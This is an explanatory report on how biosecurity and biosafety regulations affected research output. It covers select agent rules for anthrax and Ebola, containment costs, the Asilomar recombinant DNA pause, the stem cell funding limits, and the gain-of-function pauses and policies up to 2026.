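Collaboration with foreign scientists grew for Ebola but shrank for anthrax. The anthrax decline occurred in research that did not require live, virulent bacteria. The rules apply least to such work, so they don't easily explain the decline. Most researchers the team interviewed by phone thought collaboration had increased, but they said limits on sending organisms and admitting visitors made it slower.

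### Papers per million dollars

The number of papers per million dollars of research funding changed the most. The first two columns are from Morse's account of the study, and the others are calculated from them.

| | Papers per $1 million, before 2002 | Papers per $1 million, after 2002 | Cost per paper | Rise in cost | Rise relative to *Klebsiella* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 → $333,000 | 5.7 times | 3.7 times |
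| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 → $167,000 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | $38,000 → $59,000 | 1.5 times | |

Dias and colleagues described the result as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research, and news reports repeated it. But that figure comes from the raw changes. *Klebsiella* papers also became about one and a half times as expensive, although no select agent rule applied to them. Dividing by that increase gives

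anthrax: (17 ÷ 3) ÷ (26 ÷ 17) ≈ 3.7

Ebola: (14 ÷ 6) ÷ (26 ÷ 17) ≈ 1.5

These estimates are rough. The figure of 3 papers per million dollars for anthrax is rounded, and if the true value were between 2.5 and 3.5, the relative rise would be between 3.2 and 4.4 times.

As with the American and British drug figures, the Ebola result depends on how the change is measured. Ebola research produced 8 fewer papers per million dollars and *Klebsiella* research 9 fewer, so a simple difference-in-differences on those numbers would suggest that the rules did not harm Ebola research. The cost per paper, however, rose by about $95,000 for Ebola and about $20,000 for *Klebsiella*. Cost per paper is more useful here, because guards and paperwork add to the cost of each project, but the disagreement between the two measures shows how fragile the smaller estimate is.

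### Other reasons for the higher cost

The US government tightened the rules, but it also greatly increased funding for research on pathogens that could be used as weapons, and a surge in funding can by itself lower the number of papers per dollar. For example, a field that receives $10 million a year and publishes 100 papers produces 10 papers per million dollars. If its funding jumps to $50 million and new projects take three years to produce papers, it will publish about 2 papers per million dollars during those three years, even though nobody is working less efficiently.

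The gap would narrow as the new papers came out, but it probably wouldn't close. Newcomers need equipment and training, and an agency with much more money to spend will fund projects it would once have turned down. Some of the biodefence money also paid for new high-containment laboratories, which can't produce papers until they open. If the funding totals include that money, the research looks even less efficient.

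The kind of research probably changed too. Morse points out that Dias and colleagues did not allow for the rising cost of laboratory animals, especially monkeys, or of keeping infected animals in containment. It would be unethical to infect people with anthrax or Ebola to test a vaccine, so the FDA accepts evidence from animals under its Animal Rule. The government wanted vaccines and treatments, and testing them in animals is expensive. A study in 30 monkeys may lead to one paper, or to a submission to the FDA and no paper.

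*Klebsiella* research had no such boom, so comparing against it can't correct for any of this. The comparison does help correct for costs that rose for microbiologists in general. Morse mentions that universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to research grants, which would have made *Klebsiella* papers more expensive too. The relative increases of 3.7 and 1.5 times therefore combine the effects of the rules, the surge and costlier experiments, and they probably overstate the rules' effect.

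### Working in a suit

Research on lethal microbes would be slow and expensive even without rules to prevent terrorism. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* (Shurtleff, Garza and colleagues, 2012) describes work at biosafety level 4, where scientists study Ebola. Checking the full-body suit, putting it on and passing through the airlock takes at least 15 minutes. Leaving takes about 20 minutes, because the researcher showers twice, first in the suit with disinfectant. A researcher who goes out for lunch enters and leaves twice, which takes at least 70 minutes a day. Changing the suit's outer gloves and testing it for leaks adds another 15 to 30 minutes.

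Inside, researchers stay connected to an air hose and have to unplug and reconnect it to cross the room. Their suits are so noisy that they write notes to each other or mime. They wear at least two pairs of gloves, and the outer pair is always too big, which makes capping hundreds of small tubes very hard. The flat face shield keeps their eyes away from a microscope, so many laboratories attach a camera instead. Some institutions limit time inside because tired people make mistakes.

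Animal experiments are even slower. Drawing and processing blood from 24 to 30 monkeys takes four to six technicians a whole day. A post-mortem takes an hour or more, and pathologists may do no more than three in a session. If many untreated animals fall ill on the same day, the tissue may decay before the pathologists reach it. Vaccine studies for the FDA also compete with basic research for the same few rooms.

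Containment also limits which methods scientists can use. They can kill the virus in a sample with certain chemicals and take the sample out at once for gene sequencing, but blocks of tissue usually have to sit in formalin for 21 days first. Before using a new killing method, they must show that no live virus survives, which can take a month. They must count live virus, screen drugs against it and observe infected animals inside containment, unless a harmless substitute virus will do.

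Level 4 space is also expensive to build and run. According to HPAC Engineering's *Biosafety Level 4 Labs, Up Close and Personal*, 1,000 square feet of level 4 laboratory needs 6,460 square feet of support space, compared with 1,890 at level 2. The article gives construction costs of $700 to $1,200 per square foot, so a level 4 laboratory of that size would cost roughly $5 million to $9 million, including support space. Tradeline (2012) reported a comparison of eight facilities in several countries that put running costs at about $29 per square foot for level 2, $90 for level 3 and $228 for level 4.

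Ebola research already required level 4 containment before 2001, so the earlier figure of 14 papers per million dollars already included the cost of containment. Containment can explain a rise in cost only if scientists began doing more of their work inside it. Anthrax research had more room for such a shift, because much of the work on its toxins and vaccine strains can be done in ordinary laboratories. This may be one reason the cost of anthrax papers rose more.

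### What security adds

Background checks, inventories and guards add time and expense beyond what containment alone requires. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army institute, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that it took her about a month to get into the level 4 laboratory in 1998. By 2010 a new colleague needed six to nine months to get into any containment laboratory, including the level 3 one where people train for level 4. The Army adds its own checks to the federal ones, so the select agent rules are not the only cause of the longer wait. Elizabeth Casman, one of Dias's co-authors, told Grant that some researchers said the paperwork had doubled the time their work took. Scientists had to record the exact volume whenever they moved a sample from one container to another within the same laboratory.

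*Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest account of the later rules, based on interviews with scientists, safety officers and laboratory managers. One researcher spent 20 to 25 percent of his time on administration. Doctorates that involved select agents took one or two years longer than average. Checking a worker for a top-tier laboratory could cost more than $2,000, and some laboratories stopped hiring foreigners because they could not afford to pay them during the months they waited for clearance. Several institutions cut back on visiting scientists, which made it harder to train newcomers or learn techniques from other laboratories.

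The 2017 rule on killed samples was especially expensive. Testing the methods for killing samples cost from about $100,000 for two fairly mild agents to several million dollars for a laboratory with many agents. Universities usually pay for locks and guards out of their overheads, but these tests were experiments, so the money came out of research grants. The rule set no numerical standard, and institutions' biosafety committees were reluctant to approve a method that a federal inspector might later reject. Nearly a year after the rule came in, several virus laboratories were still waiting for approval.

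Berger and colleagues spoke to a limited number of people and present their findings as illustrations, not measurements. People who volunteer to discuss a rule's costs may also have suffered more from it than others. But their SARS case helps to separate the effects of security rules from those of containment. In 2012 the government listed the SARS coronavirus, a close relative of the virus that caused the Covid-19 pandemic seven years later. Laboratories already handled SARS at level 3, so the listing mainly changed the security rules, and many researchers closed their SARS programmes and moved to unlisted pathogens. One of them had worked with a select agent before and so knew what to expect. The SARS outbreak had ended years earlier, which may have made it easier to leave.

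Several universities told Berger and colleagues that they had hired few or no select agent researchers in recent years, while still hiring people to study tuberculosis and other unlisted microbes that need biosafety level 3. That suggests the problem was with select agents and not with containment, although a decline in biodefence funding could have had the same effect.

The number of registered institutions fell from 388 in 2009 to 276 by the end of 2016. Sixteen withdrew in 2016 and the total fell by 15, so hardly any new ones can have joined. Some of those that withdrew had changed their research focus or moved the work elsewhere, while others wanted less administration. Public health and veterinary laboratories found compliance particularly hard, because they test for many diseases in shared rooms and would have had to vet nearly all their staff. Some veterinary laboratories stopped testing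 for select agents altogether. Drug companies adapted more easily by paying specialist contractors to do the work. The contractors passed the cost of security on to the government, which paid for most of the research, so the same biodefence budget bought less research.

A newer policy seems to have burdened institutions much less. Since 2014, they have had to review federally funded work on certain listed agents for results that someone could misuse. This requirement is separate from the funding pauses on gain-of-function research (experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties). Most of the institutions Berger and colleagues consulted were already doing such reviews and spent little beyond staff time.

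In one survey of researchers that Morse cites, 93 percent said that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the system. It is harder to tell how much the checks improved security. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, but thefts may have been just as rare before 2002, when nobody had a full list of who held which agents. The GAO (2009), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that nobody had evaluated the cost or effectiveness of the programmes that assess workers' reliability.

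### Anthrax research in France

France adopted even stricter rules. Pierre Goossens, who worked on anthrax at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, describes them in *Bacillus anthracis, “la maladie du charbon”, Toxins, and Institut Pasteur* (2024). Breaking them can bring up to seven years in prison and a fine of up to €750,000. Any sample that may contain a stretch of more than 500 base pairs of anthrax DNA, about a ten-thousandth of the bacterium's genome, counts as a controlled agent, which scientists must declare, track and lock away. At first this applied even when a harmless microbe carried the identical sequence, but officials later made the rules more precise.

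According to Goossens, many laboratories did not want to do the tracking, and France lost part of its microbe collections as a result. Scientists also resented being treated as suspects and doubted that the rules would stop a terrorist, since anthrax occurs naturally in French soil. Waiting for official permission could delay urgent work such as identifying a strain or testing a treatment.

The Institut Pasteur ended its anthrax research in 2015. Goossens does not say that the rules caused this, and he also mentions tighter rules on animals, containment and genetic modification, and a general shift towards projects lasting only two or three years. His essay is a personal view from someone whose field had closed, and contains no figures on French output. According to Morse, Germany, by contrast, passed no new biosecurity law in response to the 2001 attacks and relied on biosafety laws, the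 oldest dating from 1900. Comparing anthrax research in the two countries might show how much the French rules affected it, but neither Morse nor Goossens makes that comparison.

Goossens is most concerned about knowledge that was never published. Anthrax researchers shared tips by word of mouth about growing the bacteria and activating their spores, and any French group that takes up the work again will have to rediscover them.

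## Did the pause on recombinant DNA set biology back?

The risks of recombinant DNA were less clear than those of anthrax and Ebola. In 1974 biologists put off some experiments because they did not know whether the work was dangerous, and it turned out to be fairly safe. Critics and defenders of the pause both estimate that it delayed science by two or three years at most. These estimates are based on recollection and judgment, and nobody seems to have measured the delay.

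### From the 1974 letter to Asilomar

To make recombinant DNA, a scientist cuts a gene out of one organism's DNA with an enzyme and uses the same enzyme to open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA from a bacterium. The cut ends stick together, so the gene becomes part of the ring. The scientist then puts the plasmid into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, which copies the gene whenever it divides. Biologists call this cloning the gene. The bacterium may also make the protein that the gene encodes. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanley Cohen of Stanford showed in 1973 that the method worked.

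The worry went back to 1971, when Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, objected that *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Berg postponed the experiment. After Boyer described the new method at a conference in 1973, the participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg.

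In July 1974 Berg's committee called for a voluntary pause. Donald Fredrickson, who became NIH's director in 1975, describes its scope in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). The committee asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses. It asked them only to "carefully weigh" joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids. The request was narrower than the two-year halt to all recombinant DNA research that some histories describe.

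Scientists called the recombinant DNA pause themselves, unlike the later pauses in funding for gain-of-function research, which the US government ordered. They seem to have kept to it. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a federal bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan reported knowing of no violations.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, voted against the final document, as did Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. An NIH committee adopted the meeting's draft as interim rules for federally funded work, and NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976.

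### How the guidelines worked

The guidelines matched containment to the assumed hazard of each experiment. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes a physical scale, from P1 (ordinary good laboratory practice) to P4 (much like today's biosafety level 4), and a biological scale, from EK1 (a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*) to EK3. EK2 required a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required scientists to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

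Biologists thought that animal DNA might contain dormant tumour viruses, so they treated it as especially risky. Work with rat genes required a laboratory with controlled air, a change of clothes and monitored waste. Work with natural human genes required P4 containment, which in practice meant a military biological warfare laboratory. NIH also had to certify each new plasmid before anyone could use it for such work.

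Some people wanted much stricter rules. On the day NIH issued the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised meeting on whether to ban all recombinant DNA research, including at Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). The council imposed a temporary moratorium, lifted it early in 1977 and set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. Several other local governments passed moratoria. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills over a few years, but none became law.

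Meanwhile, the evidence was becoming more reassuring. Scientists found that bacteria exchange genes in nature, and tests showed that weakened strains carrying a new plasmid were very safe. They also found that stretches of unused DNA interrupt animal genes. Bacteria can't remove these stretches, so a bacterium with a natural animal gene was unlikely to make the animal's protein. NIH began loosening the rules on animal DNA in late 1978, and by about 1982 it had left what little oversight remained to local institutions.

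Some scientists thought this was too slow. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, one of the organisers of Asilomar, was complaining that the NIH committee was starting to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency. LeRoy Walters, a Georgetown University ethicist, served three terms on the committee. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, *The Recombinant DNA Controversy*, he argues that the strictness of the first guidelines mattered less than their lack of a clear process for revision. They allowed amendments, but a proposal to change them could look like an attempt to break them. In the memoir itself, Fredrickson adds that the Asilomar rules restricted the experiments that could have shown how large the risks were.

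### The race to clone insulin

Diabetics in the 1970s injected insulin from cattle and pigs. Three American groups tried to make bacteria produce human insulin, and the guidelines affected each group differently. *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern, 1995) gives the fullest account.

Two of the groups were university laboratories, at UCSF and at Harvard under Walter Gilbert. Both began with rats and copied natural genes from the messenger molecules that cells make when a gene is active. The third was Genentech, a company that Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson had founded in 1976. Its scientists assembled the gene from chemicals.

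| Group | Source of the gene | Where it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF | Rat | Its own laboratory | Cloned the gene in early 1977 with an uncertified plasmid, and again that spring with a certified one |
| UCSF | Human | An Eli Lilly laboratory in France | Failed in 1978, partly because material was contaminated in transit |
| Harvard | Rat | Its own laboratory | Made bacteria produce rat insulin by mid-1978 |
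| Harvard | Human | Porton Down, a British military laboratory | Failed in 1978 because the starting material was contaminated |
| Genentech | Human, synthetic | California | Made bacteria produce human insulin on 24 August 1978 |

The UCSF group broke the rules by using a plasmid, pBR322, that the NIH committee had approved in January 1977 but the NIH director had not yet certified. Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher who had arrived about six months earlier, heard of the approval by telephone and started work. His group learned of the mistake on 4 February but carried on until early March, when it confirmed that it had the gene. Ullrich then destroyed the bacteria, waited for NIH to certify an older plasmid on 18 April, and repeated the experiment. UCSF announced the result on 23 May, and Science magazine revealed the breach in September.

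This case comes closest to directly measuring how much the guidelines slowed research, because the same people did the same experiment with and without permission. Complying delayed the announcement by about 11 weeks, not counting the time the group had already spent waiting for a better plasmid before January. That figure is doubtful, though, because the group seemed to finish the second experiment within three weeks of certification. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, reports a suspicion that the published experiment was not done as described. If so, complying would have caused a longer delay. The delay also did not make the work safer, because the uncertified plasmid was the safer of the two.

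The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that scientists were asking how UCSF had finished so quickly under such strict guidelines when a Harvard group was taking considerably longer on similar experiments. The guidelines were one of Harvard's problems, but Gilbert had also given the job of getting bacteria to make the protein to a graduate student whose approach did not work. He replaced the student at the end of 1977, and a more experienced researcher succeeded within six months.

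Both university groups went abroad to work on human insulin because of the P4 requirement. Gilbert's team had a month at Porton Down and discovered the contamination only after doing much of the work, when it was too late to start again. Ullrich went to France, where the rules were slightly looser.

Genentech could work in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco and at a hospital research centre near Los Angeles because the guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic genes, which could not contain a hidden virus. Private funding alone does not explain why Genentech could do this. The guidelines bound only scientists with NIH funding, but companies generally followed them voluntarily, and both university groups went abroad for their work on human insulin even though they had company money for it.

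Yi argues that without Asilomar another team might have beaten Genentech. Boyer chose the synthetic method partly to avoid P4, and Arthur Riggs, one of the chemists' main collaborators, recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". Stern gives more weight to Genentech's focus on a single goal, since the university laboratories also had students to train and broader questions to answer. Stern also doubts that the failed trips changed the outcome. In Stern's view, Ullrich would not have beaten Genentech even if the French experiments had worked, though Gilbert might have finished at about the same time as Genentech if his trip had succeeded.

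The guidelines probably did little to delay human insulin. Neither university group had made bacteria produce even rat insulin until 1978, so the P4 rule was not their only obstacle. Lilly first sold the new insulin in 1983, after several years of raising yields, building plants and getting FDA approval.

The guidelines may have affected the direction of research more than its speed. By making natural human genes so hard to work with, they favoured building genes from known sequences. This method was better for manufacturing, but it reveals less about how cells control their genes than copying natural genes does. The loss to biology was limited because researchers could use rat genes to answer many of the same questions.

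### How long was the delay?

Walters, who had helped to run the regulatory system, made an informed guess in 2000 that Asilomar and the NIH committee were unlikely to have set recombinant DNA research back by "more than 2 or 3 years at the most". In the DNA Learning Center interview *Initial feelings on Asilomar meeting, James Watson*, Watson, who disliked the system, also put the delay at a couple of years, in which "I just thought about regulations, not about science".

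The dates make these figures plausible. Almost two years passed between the July 1974 letter and the guidelines. Scientists who wanted to clone natural human genes then faced the P4 requirement for about two and a half years, until NIH began to loosen the rules. The method was not ready for most of them until UCSF's rat experiment in 1977, so the requirement probably delayed them by less than two years. Others lost time to paperwork. NIH held up the recombinant DNA grants of Charles Thomas at Harvard Medical School for five months because an agreement was missing, and investigators then found that he had followed the guidelines.

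During the pause, groups at Harvard and Cambridge University developed ways of reading DNA sequences that cut the time needed by about 90 percent, and chemists improved methods for building genes. This work had started earlier and would probably have gone ahead anyway, but it gave biologists something useful to do while they waited and made cloning much more productive once it resumed.

None of these accounts includes a count of papers or patents, and a count would be hard to interpret. The method was only a year old when the pause began, so there is no earlier trend to compare with. Research grew so fast after 1976 that a graph of publications would show a boom whether or not the rules had slowed it. Other countries would make a poor control group, because the pause was international and industrial countries loosened their rules at roughly the same time. Work on sequencing or synthetic genes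 would also make a poor control group, because the rules pushed people and money towards it.

### Was the pause needless?

Watson signed the 1974 letter but soon changed his mind. In 1978 he wrote *Trying to bury Asilomar* and *Democratization of the Asilomar Folly*. Critics argue that the precautions prevented little or nothing, because the feared organisms never appeared.

Defenders reply that nobody could have known this in 1974. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, points out that a small chance of a very bad outcome can justify caution, so the people who called for a pause need not have thought disaster likely. Scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors knew enough to dismiss the risk. Whether or not the risk was real, the rules also improved laboratory safety, which Berg later named as one of Asilomar's most important results. Many of the biochemists moving into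 the field had little training in handling microbes, and some sucked up virus cultures by mouth through a tube plugged with cotton.

The other defence is that if scientists had not regulated themselves, Congress might have done it for them, and a law would have been much harder to loosen than NIH guidelines. Cook-Deegan thinks Congress came close. If news of the UCSF breach had come out in the spring of 1977, when Congress was considering several bills, it might have led to a stricter and less flexible system. But Cook-Deegan also lists other reasons the bills failed, including the growing evidence of safety, the first successes in cloning useful genes, and heavy lobbying by scientists.

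The pause may even have helped create the threat of legislation. The public learned from it that leading biologists considered their own work potentially dangerous, and the fights in Cambridge and Congress came afterwards. Fredrickson wrote that the scientists had put their own freedom at risk by restricting themselves. Without the pause, there might have been no bills to head off. But a reporter might instead have discovered the Stanford plan to put a tumour virus into gut bacteria, and Congress might have acted in alarm. Both accounts fit what happened, and no other country kept working without a pause long enough to show which is right.

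## What happened when government stopped funding one kind of experiment?

Biologists called the 1974 pause themselves, but the US government has since restricted several lines of research by withholding money. The best-measured case is human embryonic stem cell research, which faced funding limits from August 2001. The limits were based on moral objections to destroying embryos rather than on safety, but they worked much like the later funding bans on gain-of-function research, whose effects nobody seems to have measured.

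### The 2001 stem cell policy

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any of the body's 200 or so types of cell. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human ones in 1998. He used money from the biotechnology company Geron because Congress had barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. In August 2000 the NIH invited proposals for funding to work on cells that others had already extracted. The new Bush administration put those proposals on hold in early 2001.

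On 9 August 2001 President Bush announced a compromise that let federal money pay for research on existing cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory) but not for making or studying new ones. States, companies and donors could fund either kind of research, but a scientist who also had federal money had to keep two separate laboratories. Most of the existing lines were of little use for treating patients because mouse cells had contaminated them.

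The policy allowed less federal funding than scientists had hoped for, but no federal grant had paid for this research before. By 2005 the government was spending about $24 million a year on it. President Obama lifted the policy's limits in March 2009.

### Counting the papers that followed

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much American scientists would otherwise have published. They started with 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells, from a list the NIH drew up two months before the policy. They counted the papers that cited these 16 each year until 2007, separating those with a lead contact in the United States from the rest. They reasoned that anyone building on the early discoveries would almost have to cite at least one of them.

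Their control group was 51 founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered that field in 1998 too, it was just as fashionable, and no policy restricted it. The estimate compares two ratios. Suppose American citations to the stem cell papers doubled while foreign ones quadrupled, and citations to the RNA interference papers quadrupled everywhere. The estimate would be

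(2 ÷ 4) ÷ (4 ÷ 4) = 0.5

so American stem cell research would be at half its expected level.

| Period | American output compared with the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–03 | 59% lower |
| 2004–07 | 29% lower |
| 2007 alone | no detectable difference |

Furman and colleagues estimated the shortfall at 35 to 40 percent over the whole period. It was largest in 2003 and had disappeared by 2007.

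Papers from the 25 leading American universities fell by about 33 percent on average, and those from other American institutions by about 46 percent. The leading universities had almost fully recovered by the end, but the others only partly. Rich universities could replace federal money. Harvard's stem cell institute, founded in 2004, had about $50 million from donors by 2006. The first state grants went out in December 2005, too late to start the recovery. Americans could also work with foreign researchers. Papers by these joint teams fell in 2001 but showed no effect after that.

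### Uncertainty or the policy itself?

Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. Bush announced the policy in August 2001, so it can have affected very few of the papers published that year. They suggest that uncertainty caused the fall, because the presidential election was close, the candidates disagreed about stem cells, and the NIH then stopped considering proposals.

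Uncertainty could well have discouraged scientists, since few people will set up a laboratory for work that may lose its funding. But the election was not settled until December 2000, so there was little time for even uncertainty to halve the number of papers published in 2001. Part of that early gap probably had another cause, such as foreign groups expanding quickly. Furman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the policy from that of the uncertainty around it.

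The size of the gap also depends on the control group. The American shortfall is similar when the comparison is with other papers in the same journals, but it is significant only in 2002 and 2003 when the comparison is with research on adult and animal stem cells. Furman and colleagues distrust the second comparison because stem cell scientists could easily switch from human embryonic cells to other kinds. But switching would have increased American work on the other cells and made the gap look larger. Either the dispute discouraged all kinds of American stem cell research, or the United States was losing ground in the field for other reasons.

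Foreign scientists may not be a reliable comparison group either. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, cite interviews with people in China, India and Brazil who said that American reluctance had given their countries an opportunity. If the policy encouraged foreign research, comparing American scientists with foreign ones overstates the American loss.

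### Where the work went

Vakili and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion. They collected 79,939 stem cell papers published between 1980 and 2010, including 1,847 on human embryonic cells, and compared where the authors worked. They also classified other countries' rules on embryonic stem cells as flexible or restrictive.

| Share of papers by authors in | Human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
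|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with restrictive rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The American share of research was as high for embryonic cells as for the unrestricted fields, so Vakili and colleagues found no significant effect on total American output. Countries such as Germany, Japan and Italy did much worse. Restrictive countries typically made the research illegal, while the United States only withheld federal money.

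The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Vakili and colleagues also found that American scientists lagged at first. Only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells appeared in the five years after Thomson's discovery, about 2 percent of the decade's total, so a steep early fall hardly changes the count for the whole decade. Furman and colleagues counted far more papers in those years because they included any paper that cited the early work, and many of those were probably reviews or studies of other cells. Both methods have limits, since a laboratory can cite the early work without using the cells, and Americans might have had a 40 percent share, rather than 34 percent, without the policy.

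Both teams found that the work moved. California, Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts and New Jersey began funding it in 2005 and 2006. The number of papers followed similar trends across the states until about 2007, then rose sharply in those five and fell in states that offered no funding. California produced 30 percent of the American papers. Almost 30 percent of American papers had a foreign co-author, and Americans worked with partners in countries with flexible rules 3.9 times as often as with partners in countries with restrictive ones. In research on other stem cells and RNA interference, the ratio was only 1.5.

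Vakili and colleagues report that a 2014 study by Moon and Cho found a decline in the experiments Bush had specifically excluded from funding. American work on deriving new cell lines fell by about 6 percent relative to American work on embryonic stem cells overall. Such work made up less than a tenth of all papers on these cells, so a fall in it would barely affect the total.

Stem cell policy is still changing. In January 2026 the NIH stopped considering new embryonic stem cell lines for its approved list while it assessed alternatives, according to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of policy changes. Lines already on the list remain eligible for funding.

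### The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new projects that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread, and encouraged scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily (BioWorld, *Regulatory front*, 2014). The worry was that an altered virus might escape from a laboratory and start an epidemic. Supporters of the research want to know which changes would make a natural virus dangerous, so they can watch for them and prepare vaccines.

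The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and added an extra round of review for such grants (The Verge, *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding*, 2017). Some scientists whose work fell under the new system found it slow, opaque and restrictive, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024).

No study seems to have estimated how much research the pause prevented. The pause covered a few viruses for three years, and few laboratories can do this work, so a comparison like the one for stem cells would have very little data. Counting all papers on these viruses would be a poor measure, because most report experiments that the pause did not affect.

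### The 2025 suspensions

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded gain-of-function research that could be dangerous and to write a new policy. On 18 June the NIH told grantees it would terminate or suspend such projects, and gave them until the end of the month to report whether their work was affected. The notice, as quoted in the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), defined the research as work that could cause disease by making an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible.

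The NIH suspended more than 40 awards that summer. At least 22 concerned tuberculosis, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), an organisation that campaigns for tuberculosis and HIV research. The NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, identified another 172 awards for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group also cites a Washington Post report that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that the agency's reviewers considered safe.

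Tuberculosis is an unlikely candidate for a laboratory-made pandemic because it spreads slowly, doctors can treat it, and it already kills more people than any other single infectious agent. Most of the suspended projects used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium survive antibiotics or evade the immune system. Twelve fell under a clause in the order about making a microbe resistant to treatment. Treatment Action Group argues that the projects studied resistance that already exists. The group opposes the suspensions, so it isn't neutral about the projects' safety, but NIH reviewers had apparently agreed with it about some of them.

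### The July 2026 policy

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026. It covers any microbe or toxin that can cause harm, whereas earlier policies relied largely on lists of pathogens. It bans federal funding for work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society.

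The seven are making an agent more harmful (including by creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image molecules); weakening immunity or vaccines against it; making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect; making it more stable or easier to spread; changing which hosts or tissues it infects; making a population more susceptible to it; and creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent. The policy also bans funding for life sciences research in countries the government considers a concern. Purely computational work, such as designing an agent on a computer, can still be funded unless it involves one of those countries or their institutions.

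A scientist who applies for federal money must state in writing whether the project might produce one of these outcomes. If so, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh the project's risks and benefits. If an agency wants to fund it, the scientist and committee write a fuller assessment and a safety plan, and a new national review body makes a recommendation, ideally within 90 days. A scientist who fails to recognise and report banned work can lose current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

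In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya argues that this research can endanger American lives and that the public needs strong and transparent oversight. The policy rests on the judgement that some experiments carry risks that no likely benefit would justify. It exempts the development of essential medical products, and officials maintain that it will not impede ordinary research.

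The American Society for Microbiology disagrees, arguing that the banned categories are so broad that stopping that research would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Allen Segal, the society's strategy chief, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, who thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases.

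Criticism from Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist, is more telling because he has long wanted tighter controls on this work. He told Reardon that in practice the policy could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Two years earlier, he had given the previous policy an A minus for being clearer than its predecessor, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024).

The policy's wording supports Lipsitch. It uses the same seven outcomes to define both the research that the government bans and the research that it may fund after review. The difference is whether the work has a "substantial risk" of producing one of those outcomes or merely "could potentially" produce it, and a scientist has to decide this before doing the experiment. According to a footnote, officials should weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, which suggests some room for judgement even in the banned category.

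The penalties encourage caution. A scientist who needlessly reports a harmless project loses some months to paperwork, while one who fails to report a banned project may lose five years of funding. Some scientists will probably choose another topic.

### How many projects are still on hold?

The suspensions have continued under the policy that was meant to replace them. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced on 28 July that projects already identified would stay paused until the agency issued its own instructions. The deadline for those instructions was 17 November, 120 days after the policy's date, but another passage gives agencies 180 days, until mid-January 2027.

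The agencies' guidance seems to be late. Harvard Medical School, whose list includes an NIH notice of 16 November, still advises institutions to watch for it. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), published in September by the Chinese news site Huxiu, reported 40 suspended projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. It said the NIH had also halted some antibody research with no direct link to a pathogen. If the NIH has lifted none of the suspensions since, scientists have now waited about 17 months.

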